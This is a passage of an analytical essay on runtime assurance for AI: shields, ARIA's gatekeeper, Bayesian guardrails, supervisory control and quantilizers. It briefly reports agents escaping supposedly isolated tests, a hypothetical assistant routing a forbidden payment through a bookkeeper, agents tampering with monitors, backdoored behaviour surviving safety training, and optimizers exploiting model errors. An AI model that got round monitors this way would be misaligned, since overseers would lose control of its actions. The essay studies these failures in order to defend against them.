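Like a shield, the framework has an environment model and a specification. It also has a verifier that checks a system against them. In the formal definition, a policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The environment model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range.

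The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probabilities. A model of a power grid might include the chance of a storm but allow for any action by a saboteur. The verifier would then have to check the policy against every action the saboteur could take.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are examples from their scales:

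| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Formal rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

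The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees require at least level 8. A level 8 verifier can stop early and report how much it has left unchecked. A level 7 verifier would check every case if it ran forever, but nobody knows how much it has left unchecked when it stops.

A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even if finding it took a powerful AI. People can therefore trust the proof without trusting the AI, just as they can trust a sorted list that Sha's verified component has checked without trusting the program that sorted it.

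### A proof before deployment or a check before each action

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, built a programme around this approach. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keeps that behaviour within agreed limits. The first uses might be balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials.

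In the main version of the plan, AI systems help experts write the environment model and the specification, and people review every change. Other AI systems train a controller and search for a proof that it is safe. The controller goes into service only if a verified checker accepts the proof. The proof must show that for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some limit p.

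Dalrymple gives an example of such a specification:

P(someone is harmed who would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

The formula limits the probability of an event, so an accident that injures one person counts the same as one that kills thousands. The choice of baseline also matters. If a grid would black out without its controller, the formula ignores harm to anyone the blackout would have harmed anyway.

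A proof completed before deployment is not runtime assurance by itself, because it does not require a monitor to check each action. Dalrymple includes runtime assurance as an alternative, in which a fast verifier would run in a Black-Box Simplex loop and certify before each action that the backup could very likely still recover afterwards. The verifier would only need to check what could follow from the current situation, whereas a proof before deployment has to cover every starting condition. However, the verifier must finish before the next action is due.

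The thesis also recommends monitoring controllers that already have a proof. Software would compare incoming data with the environment model, especially the claims the proof depends on, and flag any mismatch. If the model appears to be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI and handing control to a trusted backup, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot safely lose its controller on the road. Monitoring can catch errors that the proof cannot, but only if they show up in the data early enough. A car's loss of braking power might not show up in time.

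A revised edition of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) made the backup a standard part of the plan. The backup would satisfy the specification in more situations than the main policy but perform less well. The verifier could also act as a shield during training.

The revision also relaxed the definition of a guarantee to include estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided the system also searches for worst cases. This corresponds to level 7, one below the minimum for strong guarantees. A monitor that has to decide within seconds would have no proven bound on the error of such an estimate.

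### Which parts limit the optimizer

Nearly all the restrictions in these plans apply to what the AI may do. Dalrymple and colleagues say their framework does not depend on how developers produced the main AI, which may remain impossible to interpret. The verifier acts as a gate on the AI's outputs. The framework does not prescribe a method for confining the AI, but every output must still pass through the gate, a requirement called complete mediation.

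Requiring a safety proof before deployment restricts the controller itself. Developers may have to retrain, prune or compress a network until they can prove it safe, so some high-performing networks will never qualify. This favors networks that are easy to verify, but a network that passes may still optimize as hard as it can.

Dalrymple's thesis also limits the AI systems that help write models and specifications to roughly human-level ability, while the controller and the proof search may be far beyond human level. This makes sense because people have to audit the models and specifications, whereas a simple program can check a proof.

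Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to mild optimization when they require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a system can fully satisfy a requirement to keep the probability of harm below 1 in 10,000, but it could pursue "make people as safe as possible" without end. The rule covers only the safety specification, so the AI may still maximize profit or speed as long as it meets that specification. In an earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple went further and asked for satisficing policies, which stop at a good enough result.

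### A guardrail for competing hypotheses

A monitor may have many possible environment models and no way to tell which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a probabilistic guardrail for this case. Before each action, the monitor would calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action violates the safety specification in the current context, and would reject the action if the bound is too high.

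The method is Bayesian. Each hypothesis about the world starts with a weight, called its prior, and data raise or lower that weight to give its posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the central step as a search for "cautious but plausible hypotheses", meaning ones that predict danger and still fit the evidence.

A simple bound of this kind works as follows. Let w(h) be the posterior weight of hypothesis h, and let r(h, a) be the probability of harm that h predicts for action a. The monitor finds the hypothesis h′ that maximizes

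w(h) × r(h, a)

and uses r(h′, a) as its bound. If h* is the true hypothesis, then by construction

w(h′) × r(h′, a) ≥ w(h*) × r(h*, a).

So if the true hypothesis has at least as much weight as h′, its predicted risk cannot exceed the bound.

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid proposes switching off a line. One hypothesis, with a weight of 99%, gives a 0.1% chance of a blackout. Another, with a weight of 1%, gives a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so a monitor with a 1% limit that used the average would allow the action. The cautious monitor instead multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its chance of a blackout and picks the hypothesis with the larger product. This is the second hypothesis (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, compared with 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 for the first), so the monitor uses 50% as its bound on the risk and rejects the action.

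The bound can fail if the evidence is misleading. If the second hypothesis had a weight of only 0.1%, the monitor would pick the first and set the bound at 0.1%. But if the second were true, the AI would take an action with a 50% chance of causing a blackout.

Bengio and colleagues prove results for two settings. In the easier one, the data are independent and come from an unchanging process. With enough data, the true hypothesis normally outweighs every rival that makes different predictions, and the simple bound holds. This argument gives no way to determine when the monitor has enough data.

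The other setting is more realistic, because the process may change and earlier events may affect later ones. The true hypothesis may then never have the most weight. But by a standard result in probability, its weight never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. A monitor can therefore consider every hypothesis at or above that floor and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. For 99% confidence, and a true hypothesis with a prior of at least 1 in 1,000, the floor is 1 in 100,000. A single hypothesis with that much weight would be enough to block an action if it predicted disaster, so the monitor could be very restrictive until it had gathered a lot of data.

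The prior must include the true hypothesis. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, identifies this as one of the paper's main assumptions, along with the requirement that the hypotheses be countable, meaning they can be listed in order. If every hypothesis omits a danger, the guardrail misses it too, as a shield would.

Exact Bayesian inference is also usually intractable, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. They suggest approximating it with neural networks or random sampling, but an approximation could miss the one plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds only in toy simulations small enough for exact calculation. The results matched the theory, but they do not show that an approximate version would work.

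### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate and understandable model of human behaviour. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

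Their reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01%, this is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to authorize an AI for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

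The model can handle human behaviour by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier can require safety in every case. This keeps the model understandable, but the same worst-case reasoning makes robots freeze in a crowd.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI could carry out a complicated plan to escape human control only if the world were predictable enough for planning. That is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form people cannot audit. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is true, but it does not show that people can find assumptions that are both correct and strong enough to prove anything useful.

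Another objection is that nobody has an adequate formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid a fatal crash and breaks its passenger's arm. Under this definition, the swerve caused harm if the car could have braked safely instead, but not if the only alternative was the crash. Someone still has to choose the default and compare the outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying the definition in a complex model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

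The specification becomes harder to write as the AI's task becomes more general. The harm from a chatbot's advice, for example, can depend on almost anything about the user's life. Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a strong optimizer may find actions that score well on the substitute and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI is a powerful planner.

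One proposal is to start with narrower rules. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even if they cannot define correct object recognition. AI could also suggest specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict. These proposals are convincing for cars and power grids, but less so for a general-purpose assistant.

Formal verification is also laborious, even for ordinary software, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to automate much of the work. They describe a theorem-proving AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and can act only by adding proven facts to a library, which would give it little opportunity to cause harm. Developers could also reuse specifications and verification tools, so each new system would take less work to check. Some useful guarantees do not require a model of society, such as a proof that a DNA synthesizer cannot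 make certain pathogens.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration by the original programme would persuade companies and governments to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, an agreement to do so could be stable if the restraint lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems still delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

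ARIA announced a change of plan in November 2025. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop, so a dedicated machine-learning team seemed much less valuable. ARIA stopped selecting the team partway through the process.

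Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, published the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She reported that ARIA had moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

It began with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier US defence programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. AI could make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

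This choice avoids some of the hardest objections to the original plan. To verify a firewall, engineers need a model of the software and of what an attacker can do, but not a general definition of harm. The proof covers only something an AI has made, not what the AI will do next.

The plan keeps runtime monitoring as defence in depth, an extra layer of protection in case another fails. Ammann also notes that later applications in areas such as energy and transport could combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, all certified together. Some of the funded work already extends beyond cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

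As AI takes over more of the proving, safety will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. Ammann's programme therefore also funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification does not match what they want. She leaves open how much AI can contribute to this work, because that depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

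## Why engineers restrict the actions and not the optimizer

ARIA's gatekeeper has much the same layout as the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, and so do the designs that came between them.

| Design | Primary controller | What the monitor checks | Source of the model | Fallback | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Complex control software | Whether the backup could still recover | Equations of motion, sometimes experiments | Simple trusted controller | Proof, if the model is right |
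| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Whether the predicted recovery path touches the terrain | Terrain map and aircraft simulation | Roll upright and pull up | No proof; flight tests and service record |
| Shield | Reinforcement learner | Whether an action keeps the system safe, or its risk within a limit | Finite model, from engineers or data | Another action that the shield allows | Absolute or probabilistic proof, relative to the model |
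| Safety filter | Robot controller, often a neural network | Whether a command keeps the robot in the safe set | Equations of motion with bounded disturbances | Closest acceptable command, or a backup | Proof, if the safe set is valid; none for unverified learned filters |
| Language-model monitor | Language model | Tool calls, against rules and the record of the run | Record and database; usually no model of the wider world | Refuse the call | Proof that permitted calls obey the formal rules |
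| Gatekeeper (proposed) | Advanced AI | Upper bound on the probability of harm | Experts and AI systems, or many weighted hypotheses | Trusted backup or safe mode | Probability bound, so far only in toy tests |

The designs differ most in where the model comes from and what happens after a rejection. None of them depends on limiting how hard the primary controller optimizes.

### One proof for every controller

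A guarantee that holds for every possible primary controller also holds for the most dangerous one. Suppose engineers prove that the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 1,000 whichever controller they install. If they then replace a strong optimizer with a quantilizer, the system performs worse and the proven bound is still 1 in 1,000, although the actual risk may fall.

Hsu and colleagues describe this independence as a sort of separation principle, which lets different teams design the controller and the monitor.

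How often the safety system has to override the controller still matters in practice, but a weaker optimizer may need overriding more often. A student pilot flies less efficiently than an instructor and is also more likely to need Auto GCAS. In one Black-Box Simplex test, the researchers cut the controllers' numerical optimization short to make the results less safe.

### Verifying the smaller part

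A monitor is usually easier to verify than the controller it supervises. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can check the monitor without analysing complicated performance goals. This check does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. Verification methods for new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers, so waiting for direct proof that a new controller is safe could mean a long delay.

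One example is the Robotarium, a laboratory where people can remotely run their own software on a group of small robots. Verifying every program in advance would take the operators too long. Instead, a safety filter treats each program as a black box and corrects its commands to prevent damage.

Nuclear engineers have a similar reason to keep safety software apart from control software. Canadian regulations require complete separation, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012). At the Darlington nuclear plant, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control system had hundreds of thousands. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the size of a program, so ten times as much code may be far more than ten times as hard to verify.

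Separation produces one part that is small enough to analyse thoroughly, but Wassyng and colleagues do not claim that it makes the whole plant simpler. They also acknowledge that some systems cannot be completely separated, such as an operating system with a small trusted core that has to exchange data with the rest of the software. Most runtime assurance resembles that core more than a nuclear safety system, because the monitor handles every command. Separation therefore makes analysis easier only if the connection between monitor and controller stays simple.

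Engineers must still verify the monitor, and they can divide that work too. For the car approaching a wall, one proof shows that full braking stops the car in time if the gap is at least v²/(2b) when braking starts. A second shows that the monitor always starts braking before the gap falls below that distance. Together they show that the car never hits the wall. Both proofs still hold with a new driver, but a more powerful engine could invalidate the second, because the car could gain more speed between checks.

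### Rules and goals from different people

Runtime assurance also lets one group decide what must never happen and another decide what the system should achieve. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. In the Robotarium, visitors decide what the robots should do, but the operators decide what counts as dangerous, so a visitor cannot accept a few broken robots in exchange for a better experiment.

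If engineers combine task performance and safety in a single reward, they have to choose a penalty for each violation and may have to revise it when the task changes. Enforcing safety separately avoids this, but the safety rules can still be hard to write. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

### Monitors that people leave on

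The designers of Auto GCAS had a practical reason to make it interfere as little as possible, because pilots can switch it off. Suppose a monitor prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, but annoys pilots enough that they turn it off for half their flying hours. If the danger is the same throughout, it prevents only 49% of crashes. A less cautious monitor that prevents 90% and always stays on would save many more lives.

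Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to measure interference. Engineers can record how long the backup is in control, how much the monitor changes each command, and whether it acts only near the boundary. They can also compare the sizes of the safe sets.

Minimal interference is not always the right priority. False alarms are more acceptable in a lift than in a fighter aircraft, because wrongly detecting a person in the lift doorway causes a short delay and passengers can almost always take the stairs, while missing a person could cause an injury. The same reasoning may apply to a customer-service agent when refusing a tool call does little harm.

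### The maximally permissive supervisor

The mathematical ideal of least interference comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham first presented in 1982. The theory deals with systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting work or breaking down. It divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which may occur whenever the system's current state permits them (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, 2018). The supervisor observes each event and decides which controllable events to disable. In the basic theory, it cannot force an event to happen.

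*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, by Ramadge and Wonham, uses the example of a machine that is idle, working or broken. When idle, the machine can start work. It then either finishes and becomes idle again or breaks down, and it returns to idle after repair.

Suppose a factory has two such machines, and each puts its finished parts on a shelf with room for only one part. A customer collects the part at an unpredictable time. Starting a machine is controllable, and all the other events are uncontrollable. The specification is that no machine may finish a part while the shelf is full.

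The supervisor cannot stop a working machine from finishing, so it has to control when machines start. It can let a machine start only when the shelf is empty and the other machine is not working, because otherwise two parts might be ready before the customer arrives. If the other machine is broken, starting is safe because repair only makes that machine idle.

This supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning that it enforces the specification and allows every sequence of events that any other supervisor enforcing the specification would allow. A supervisor that never let the second machine run would also be safe, but it would block useful work unnecessarily.

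When the supervisor can observe every event, a unique best supervisor of this kind exists. The proof uses sets of event sequences with three properties: every sequence satisfies the specification, the beginnings of each sequence are also in the set, and no uncontrollable event can lead out of the set. Any union of such sets has the same properties, because each sequence in the union belongs to at least one of the original sets, and no uncontrollable event can lead out of that set. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one, and it contains exactly the sequences that the best supervisor allows.

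According to Wonham and colleagues, the theory required maximal permissiveness to exclude useless solutions, because a supervisor could often satisfy a specification just by disabling every controllable event. In the factory, neither machine would then ever start. The requirement was not a claim about the safety of strong optimizers, and the machines in the basic theory do not optimize anything.

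Supervisory control met resistance at first. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and a third journal eventually published the main paper. Könighofer and colleagues now list supervisory control among the techniques for computing shields. In their example of a delivery drone, the wind that blows the drone off course corresponds to an uncontrollable event in supervisory control.

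If the supervisor cannot observe every event, there may be no single best supervisor. Suppose the factory's supervisor can observe the shelf but not whether a machine has started. While the shelf is empty, it can safely allow the first machine to start, or the second, but not both, because both might then be working at once. Each choice permits work that the other forbids. A similar choice arises for probabilistic shields when a gust may carry a drone left or right.

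The number of combined states is another difficulty. Ten machines with five states each have about 10 million. Engineers can compute a separate supervisor for each rule, but the supervisors may block one another until nothing can happen. When different people write the rules, someone still has to check that the rules work together.

### Methods that change the objective

Engineers sometimes restrict what a system optimizes. Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: shaping the reward to encourage safe actions, adding a second function that measures cost, and shielding. Of these, only shielding by itself leaves the objective unchanged.

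Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery drone time worth 1 point but carries a 1% risk of collision. With a penalty of P points per collision, the expected gain from the shortcut is

1 − 0.01P.

A penalty of 200 is enough to make the drone avoid the shortcut, but not if an urgent parcel makes the shortcut worth 5 points. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety rewards are hard to weight properly, can affect performance in unintended ways and do not guarantee safety during operation.

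A cost constraint limits the expected amount of harm without putting a price on it. The learner solves the problem

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

If the normal route is free of risk and the cost constraint limits collisions to an average of d = 0.005 per flight, the best policy takes the shortcut on half of its flights, however much time the shortcut saves. Reward shaping and cost constraints both change the problem the learner solves, but neither limits how strongly it optimizes.

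A reference governor changes the target that a controller receives. If a driver sets cruise control to 20 m/s, for example, a governor might pass on only 15 m/s, which changes the cruise control's objective. But if an AI planner chose the original speed, the governor restricts the planner's output, much as a monitor would. Because the governor has to predict how the cruise control will respond, its guarantee depends on that particular controller.

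Limits on an autopilot's authority restrict only its output. For instance, designers can cap the force of the autopilot's motors so that a pilot can overpower them. A fixed cap can't replace a monitor, because a car that accelerates gently can still hit the wall, but it can let the monitor brake later. In the earlier example, where the monitor measures only position and speed, it must start braking about 29.1 metres from the wall if the car can accelerate at 8 m/s². If a cap reduces the acceleration to 3 m/s², it can start at about 27.8 metres.

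Direct limits on the search are rarer. The closest examples are in Dalrymple's plans, which at one stage included satisficing policies and later limited some supporting AI systems to roughly human-level ability.

Engineers therefore seem to limit how hard a system searches only rarely, though changing its objective is more common. They also combine changes to the objective with shielding. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that block unsafe actions and also reduce the reward for risky ones. Such penalties can make a learner less dependent on its monitor.

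It is less clear how common each method is in practice. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. They support this with a long list of applications, which shows that the method is widespread but not how often engineers choose a different one.

### When runtime assurance is unsuitable

Even with runtime assurance, Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in the primary controller. They advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, when ordinary simulation and testing provide enough confidence, or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. A monitor may also be an unnecessary complication if the system is not critical to safety or to its mission.

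A monitor also adds components that can fail, increases the evidence required for certification and gives attackers more to target. Suppose a monitor prevents 98% of a controller's accidents, but its false activations cause one accident every million hours. Adding it to a controller that would otherwise have an accident every 1,000 hours cuts the accident rate nearly fifty-fold, but adding it to one that would otherwise have an accident every 10 million hours makes accidents about ten times as frequent.

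Runtime assurance may be appropriate when a system is critical, only a complex controller can do the task, and engineers cannot certify that controller by testing or exhaustive analysis. Engineers also want confidence in the controller, which is in some tension with needing a monitor most when they have the least evidence about it. They can still gather evidence that falls short of certification, such as simulation results and records of how often the monitor intervenes.

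## Whether the practice carries over to general-purpose AI

Runtime assurance works in the engineering cases because they largely meet five conditions:

1. People can define harm in terms of states that the monitor can observe.
2. The environment model covers everything that matters for safety.
3. Every effect of the primary controller passes through the monitor (complete mediation).
4. A safe fallback always exists.
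5. The monitor can judge an action before it takes effect.

The car approaching a wall meets all five conditions. Auto GCAS lacks complete mediation, but its pilot wants to avoid a crash. A general-purpose AI system has trouble meeting each of them. For example, an assistant that runs a small company's office might write emails, edit files, order supplies and write its own programs when it needs them.

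### Defining and predicting harm

A rule against collisions is easy to state, but it does not cover all the harm that even a car can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Engineers can add a rule for this once somebody notices the problem.

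The office assistant could do some harm that is just as concrete, such as deleting the company's accounts. Other harm depends on why someone wants a piece of work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites a text, which could help a non-native speaker improve their writing or help someone plagiarize. A monitor that receives the same information in both cases has to permit the rewrite equally often in both, as Wan and colleagues proved for sensors that cannot tell dry road from ice.

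To predict harm, a monitor needs information about where things are and how they behave. This is easy to get for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace (a geofence). An ordinary navigation system gives the aircraft's position, and engineers can write down how it flies. It is harder for a self-driving car, whose monitor may need machine learning to locate other road users. The monitor then depends on the same kind of component it is meant to check.

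For the office assistant, the model would have to include who will read an email, what they already believe and what they might do next. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a model is difficult to make accurate even for a focused application, and "next to impossible for a general-purpose tool" whose developers do not know how people will use it.

The AI can also make its own environment model out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people who get used to autonomous vehicles may drive more aggressively around them. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change after deployment.

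### Closing every other route

Complete mediation can fail even in a safety test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached other organizations' real systems from supposedly isolated tests.

Even if its computer is perfectly sealed, an AI can still act through people. Suppose the office assistant may send emails but may not transfer money. It can email the bookkeeper and ask them to make the transfer. The monitor checks the email but not the payment, which the bookkeeper makes under their own authority. A rule against emails about payments would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from chasing unpaid invoices.

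### Stopping safely and in time

A train can usually stop, and a nuclear reactor's control rods drop under gravity if active control fails. Refusing a request is often just as safe for the office assistant, but if the assistant is halfway through moving the company's records to a new system, stopping may leave both copies incomplete. Könighofer and colleagues note that engineers cannot compute a shield if no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirements where possible.

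The fallback could be a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and studies agents that can ask for help. This approach is promising if the agent rarely needs to ask. An assistant that makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks for help with 1% of them would send its supervisor 100 questions a day.

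Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. People can also misread the situation, as in the 1989 Kegworth air crash, when the pilots shut down the working engine although several instruments correctly showed which one was damaged.

The monitor also has to finish its check in time. The car's monitor needs to predict only a few seconds of motion, while the effects of a contract or a hiring decision may take months to appear. A program the assistant writes has no effect until someone runs it, perhaps on data that do not exist yet.

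Some outputs are easier to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an AI could supply a proof with its answer, so that a separate program can check both the reasoning and the facts it starts from. That could work for the total on an invoice, but there is no comparable proof that a new supplier is honest. Delaying outputs can also help. If the company's mail server holds each email for an hour, a slow check has time to act before the email takes effect.

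### Why the practice might carry over anyway

A guarantee that holds for every possible action also holds when the controller is cleverer than its designers or hostile to them. Moon and Varshney compare containment verification to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. They contrast it with methods that act on the AI itself, such as safety training, whose success depends on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. In one experiment they cite, models with hidden harmful behaviour still had it after standard safety training.

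They also argue that many of the most serious failures of AI agents involve actions that software can recognize. An agent might copy confidential data to an outside server, make an irreversible payment, delete files or tamper with the systems that monitor it. A monitor can block these actions without a general definition of harm, provided it controls every route by which the agent could take them.

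The five conditions apply to a deployment, not to the model inside it, so developers can often meet them by narrowing the deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to detect other traffic. The company could similarly replace its office assistant with two narrower systems. One would draft emails for a person to send, and the other would order supplies from an approved list, up to a monthly limit. Both could use the same general-purpose model. The monitor for the ordering system would need only the list, the prices and the amount already spent.

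This makes a good case for putting monitors around general-purpose models that do specific jobs, but a much weaker case for putting them around a system that people want because it can take on any job.

### The dependability view

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. In the trustworthiness perspective, confidence rests on evidence about the AI itself, for instance from careful training and built-in safeguards. In the dependability perspective, which they favour, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they understand thoroughly.

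Engineers can usually list the hazards of a system with a specific function and build guards against them. The hazards of a general-purpose language model depend on how people use it, so its developer cannot list them in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby considered basing general rules on ethics or law, but a guard would still need an accurate picture of the situation to apply them. They also doubt that safeguards inside a language model can be independent of it, because an error in the model's picture of the world can cause both to fail. They recommend that developers provide interfaces for application builders to attach external guards.

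Even those guards would give only weak assurance, which Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively equate with about one failure in 1,000 demands. The standard for fatal aircraft accidents is about one in a billion. One failure in 1,000 decisions may be acceptable when the office assistant is ordering paper, but not when an AI is running a power grid.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it is infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. People would state the safety requirements in their own concepts, and an AGI's concepts might not correspond to them. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider guaranteed-safe AI speculative. They would rely more on aligning the AI's goals with people's, detecting harm early and making society better able to recover from it.

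Recovery does not help with irreversible harm, so for the worst outcomes the plan leaves early warning and alignment, a gap they partly acknowledge. Their claim that guarding AGI is infeasible is an expert judgement and not a proof. Their scepticism about AGI rests partly on the opinion, kept in their June 2025 revision, that language models have no model of the world. Progress since then has made that opinion harder to defend, but the hazards of more capable systems are also harder to list in advance.

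### When an optimizer finds the error

Where the environment model is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the risk depends on which actions the controller chooses. A weak controller runs into the model's errors only by chance, but a strong optimizer may choose actions that lead to them if doing so improves its score.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites examples of this from simulations. Researchers trained virtual creatures to swim or walk, and some got free energy by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled collisions or approximated motion. This helped them move effectively in the simulated world, but the researchers had not intended to reward it.

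Suppose the office assistant's monitor permits a harmful action because the monitor's model wrongly classifies it as harmless, and that a competent employee doing the same job would take that action once in a million decisions. If the action scores better than any alternative, an optimizer may take it every time. Over 10,000 decisions, the employee would cause an expected 0.01 accidents and the optimizer up to 10,000.

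This depends on whether exploiting the error raises the optimizer's score and whether the optimizer can find the error. An optimizer has no reason to take a harmful action that scores badly, and may take it even less often than the employee does. If the optimizer copied the employee's behaviour and relied on chance, it would take about a million decisions on average to find the error, but a controller with a better model of the world than the monitor's could find it without trying the action first.

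Ordinary testing is unlikely to find all such errors beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Phil Koopman of a system with 100,000 hidden faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion demands, so the system fails about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, testers would have encountered only about 1% of the faults. The remaining faults would appear just as rarely in ordinary use, but an optimizer that benefits from one of them could trigger it repeatedly.

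The training experiments described earlier did not test this effect directly. The simulated creatures show that optimizers can exploit errors in a model, but not how often a monitor for a real machine or agent would contain an error worth exploiting.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

A quantilizer limits how much optimization can increase the frequency of a rare action. Suppose it chooses from a million actions that the employee would be equally likely to take, and one of them is the unmodelled hazard. With q = 0.01, it ranks the actions by score, keeps the best 10,000 and picks one at random. If the hazard is among those 10,000, the quantilizer picks it once in 10,000 decisions on average, and otherwise never.

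In general, if the base policy takes action a with probability D(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability at most

D(a)/q.

According to MIRI's summary of Jessica Taylor's original paper, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, and no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm performs better.

For a hazard that the base policy hits once in a million decisions, the bounds are as follows:

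| q | Hits per decision, at most | Expected hits in 10,000 decisions, at most | Chance of at least one hit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the employee) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is far safer than an optimizer that hits the hazard every time, but one expected hit is still too many if the harm is irreversible. To keep the chance of any hit in n decisions below δ, it is enough to choose

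q ≥ np/δ,

where p is the base policy's chance of a hit per decision. For a 5% limit over 10,000 decisions, q must be at least 0.2. For a million decisions, it would have to be at least 20, which is impossible, because even the employee would probably hit the hazard by then.

### What the bound assumes

The base policy has to be safe, and stay safe, in the conditions where the quantilizer operates. If a change in the company's software made the employee's usual actions a hundred times more dangerous, every limit in the table would also be a hundred times higher.

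The bound on expected harm also assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose the employee occasionally does great harm and occasionally does great good, the score includes neither, and the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. The bound on how often it takes each action would still hold, but the employee's average would no longer limit the expected harm.

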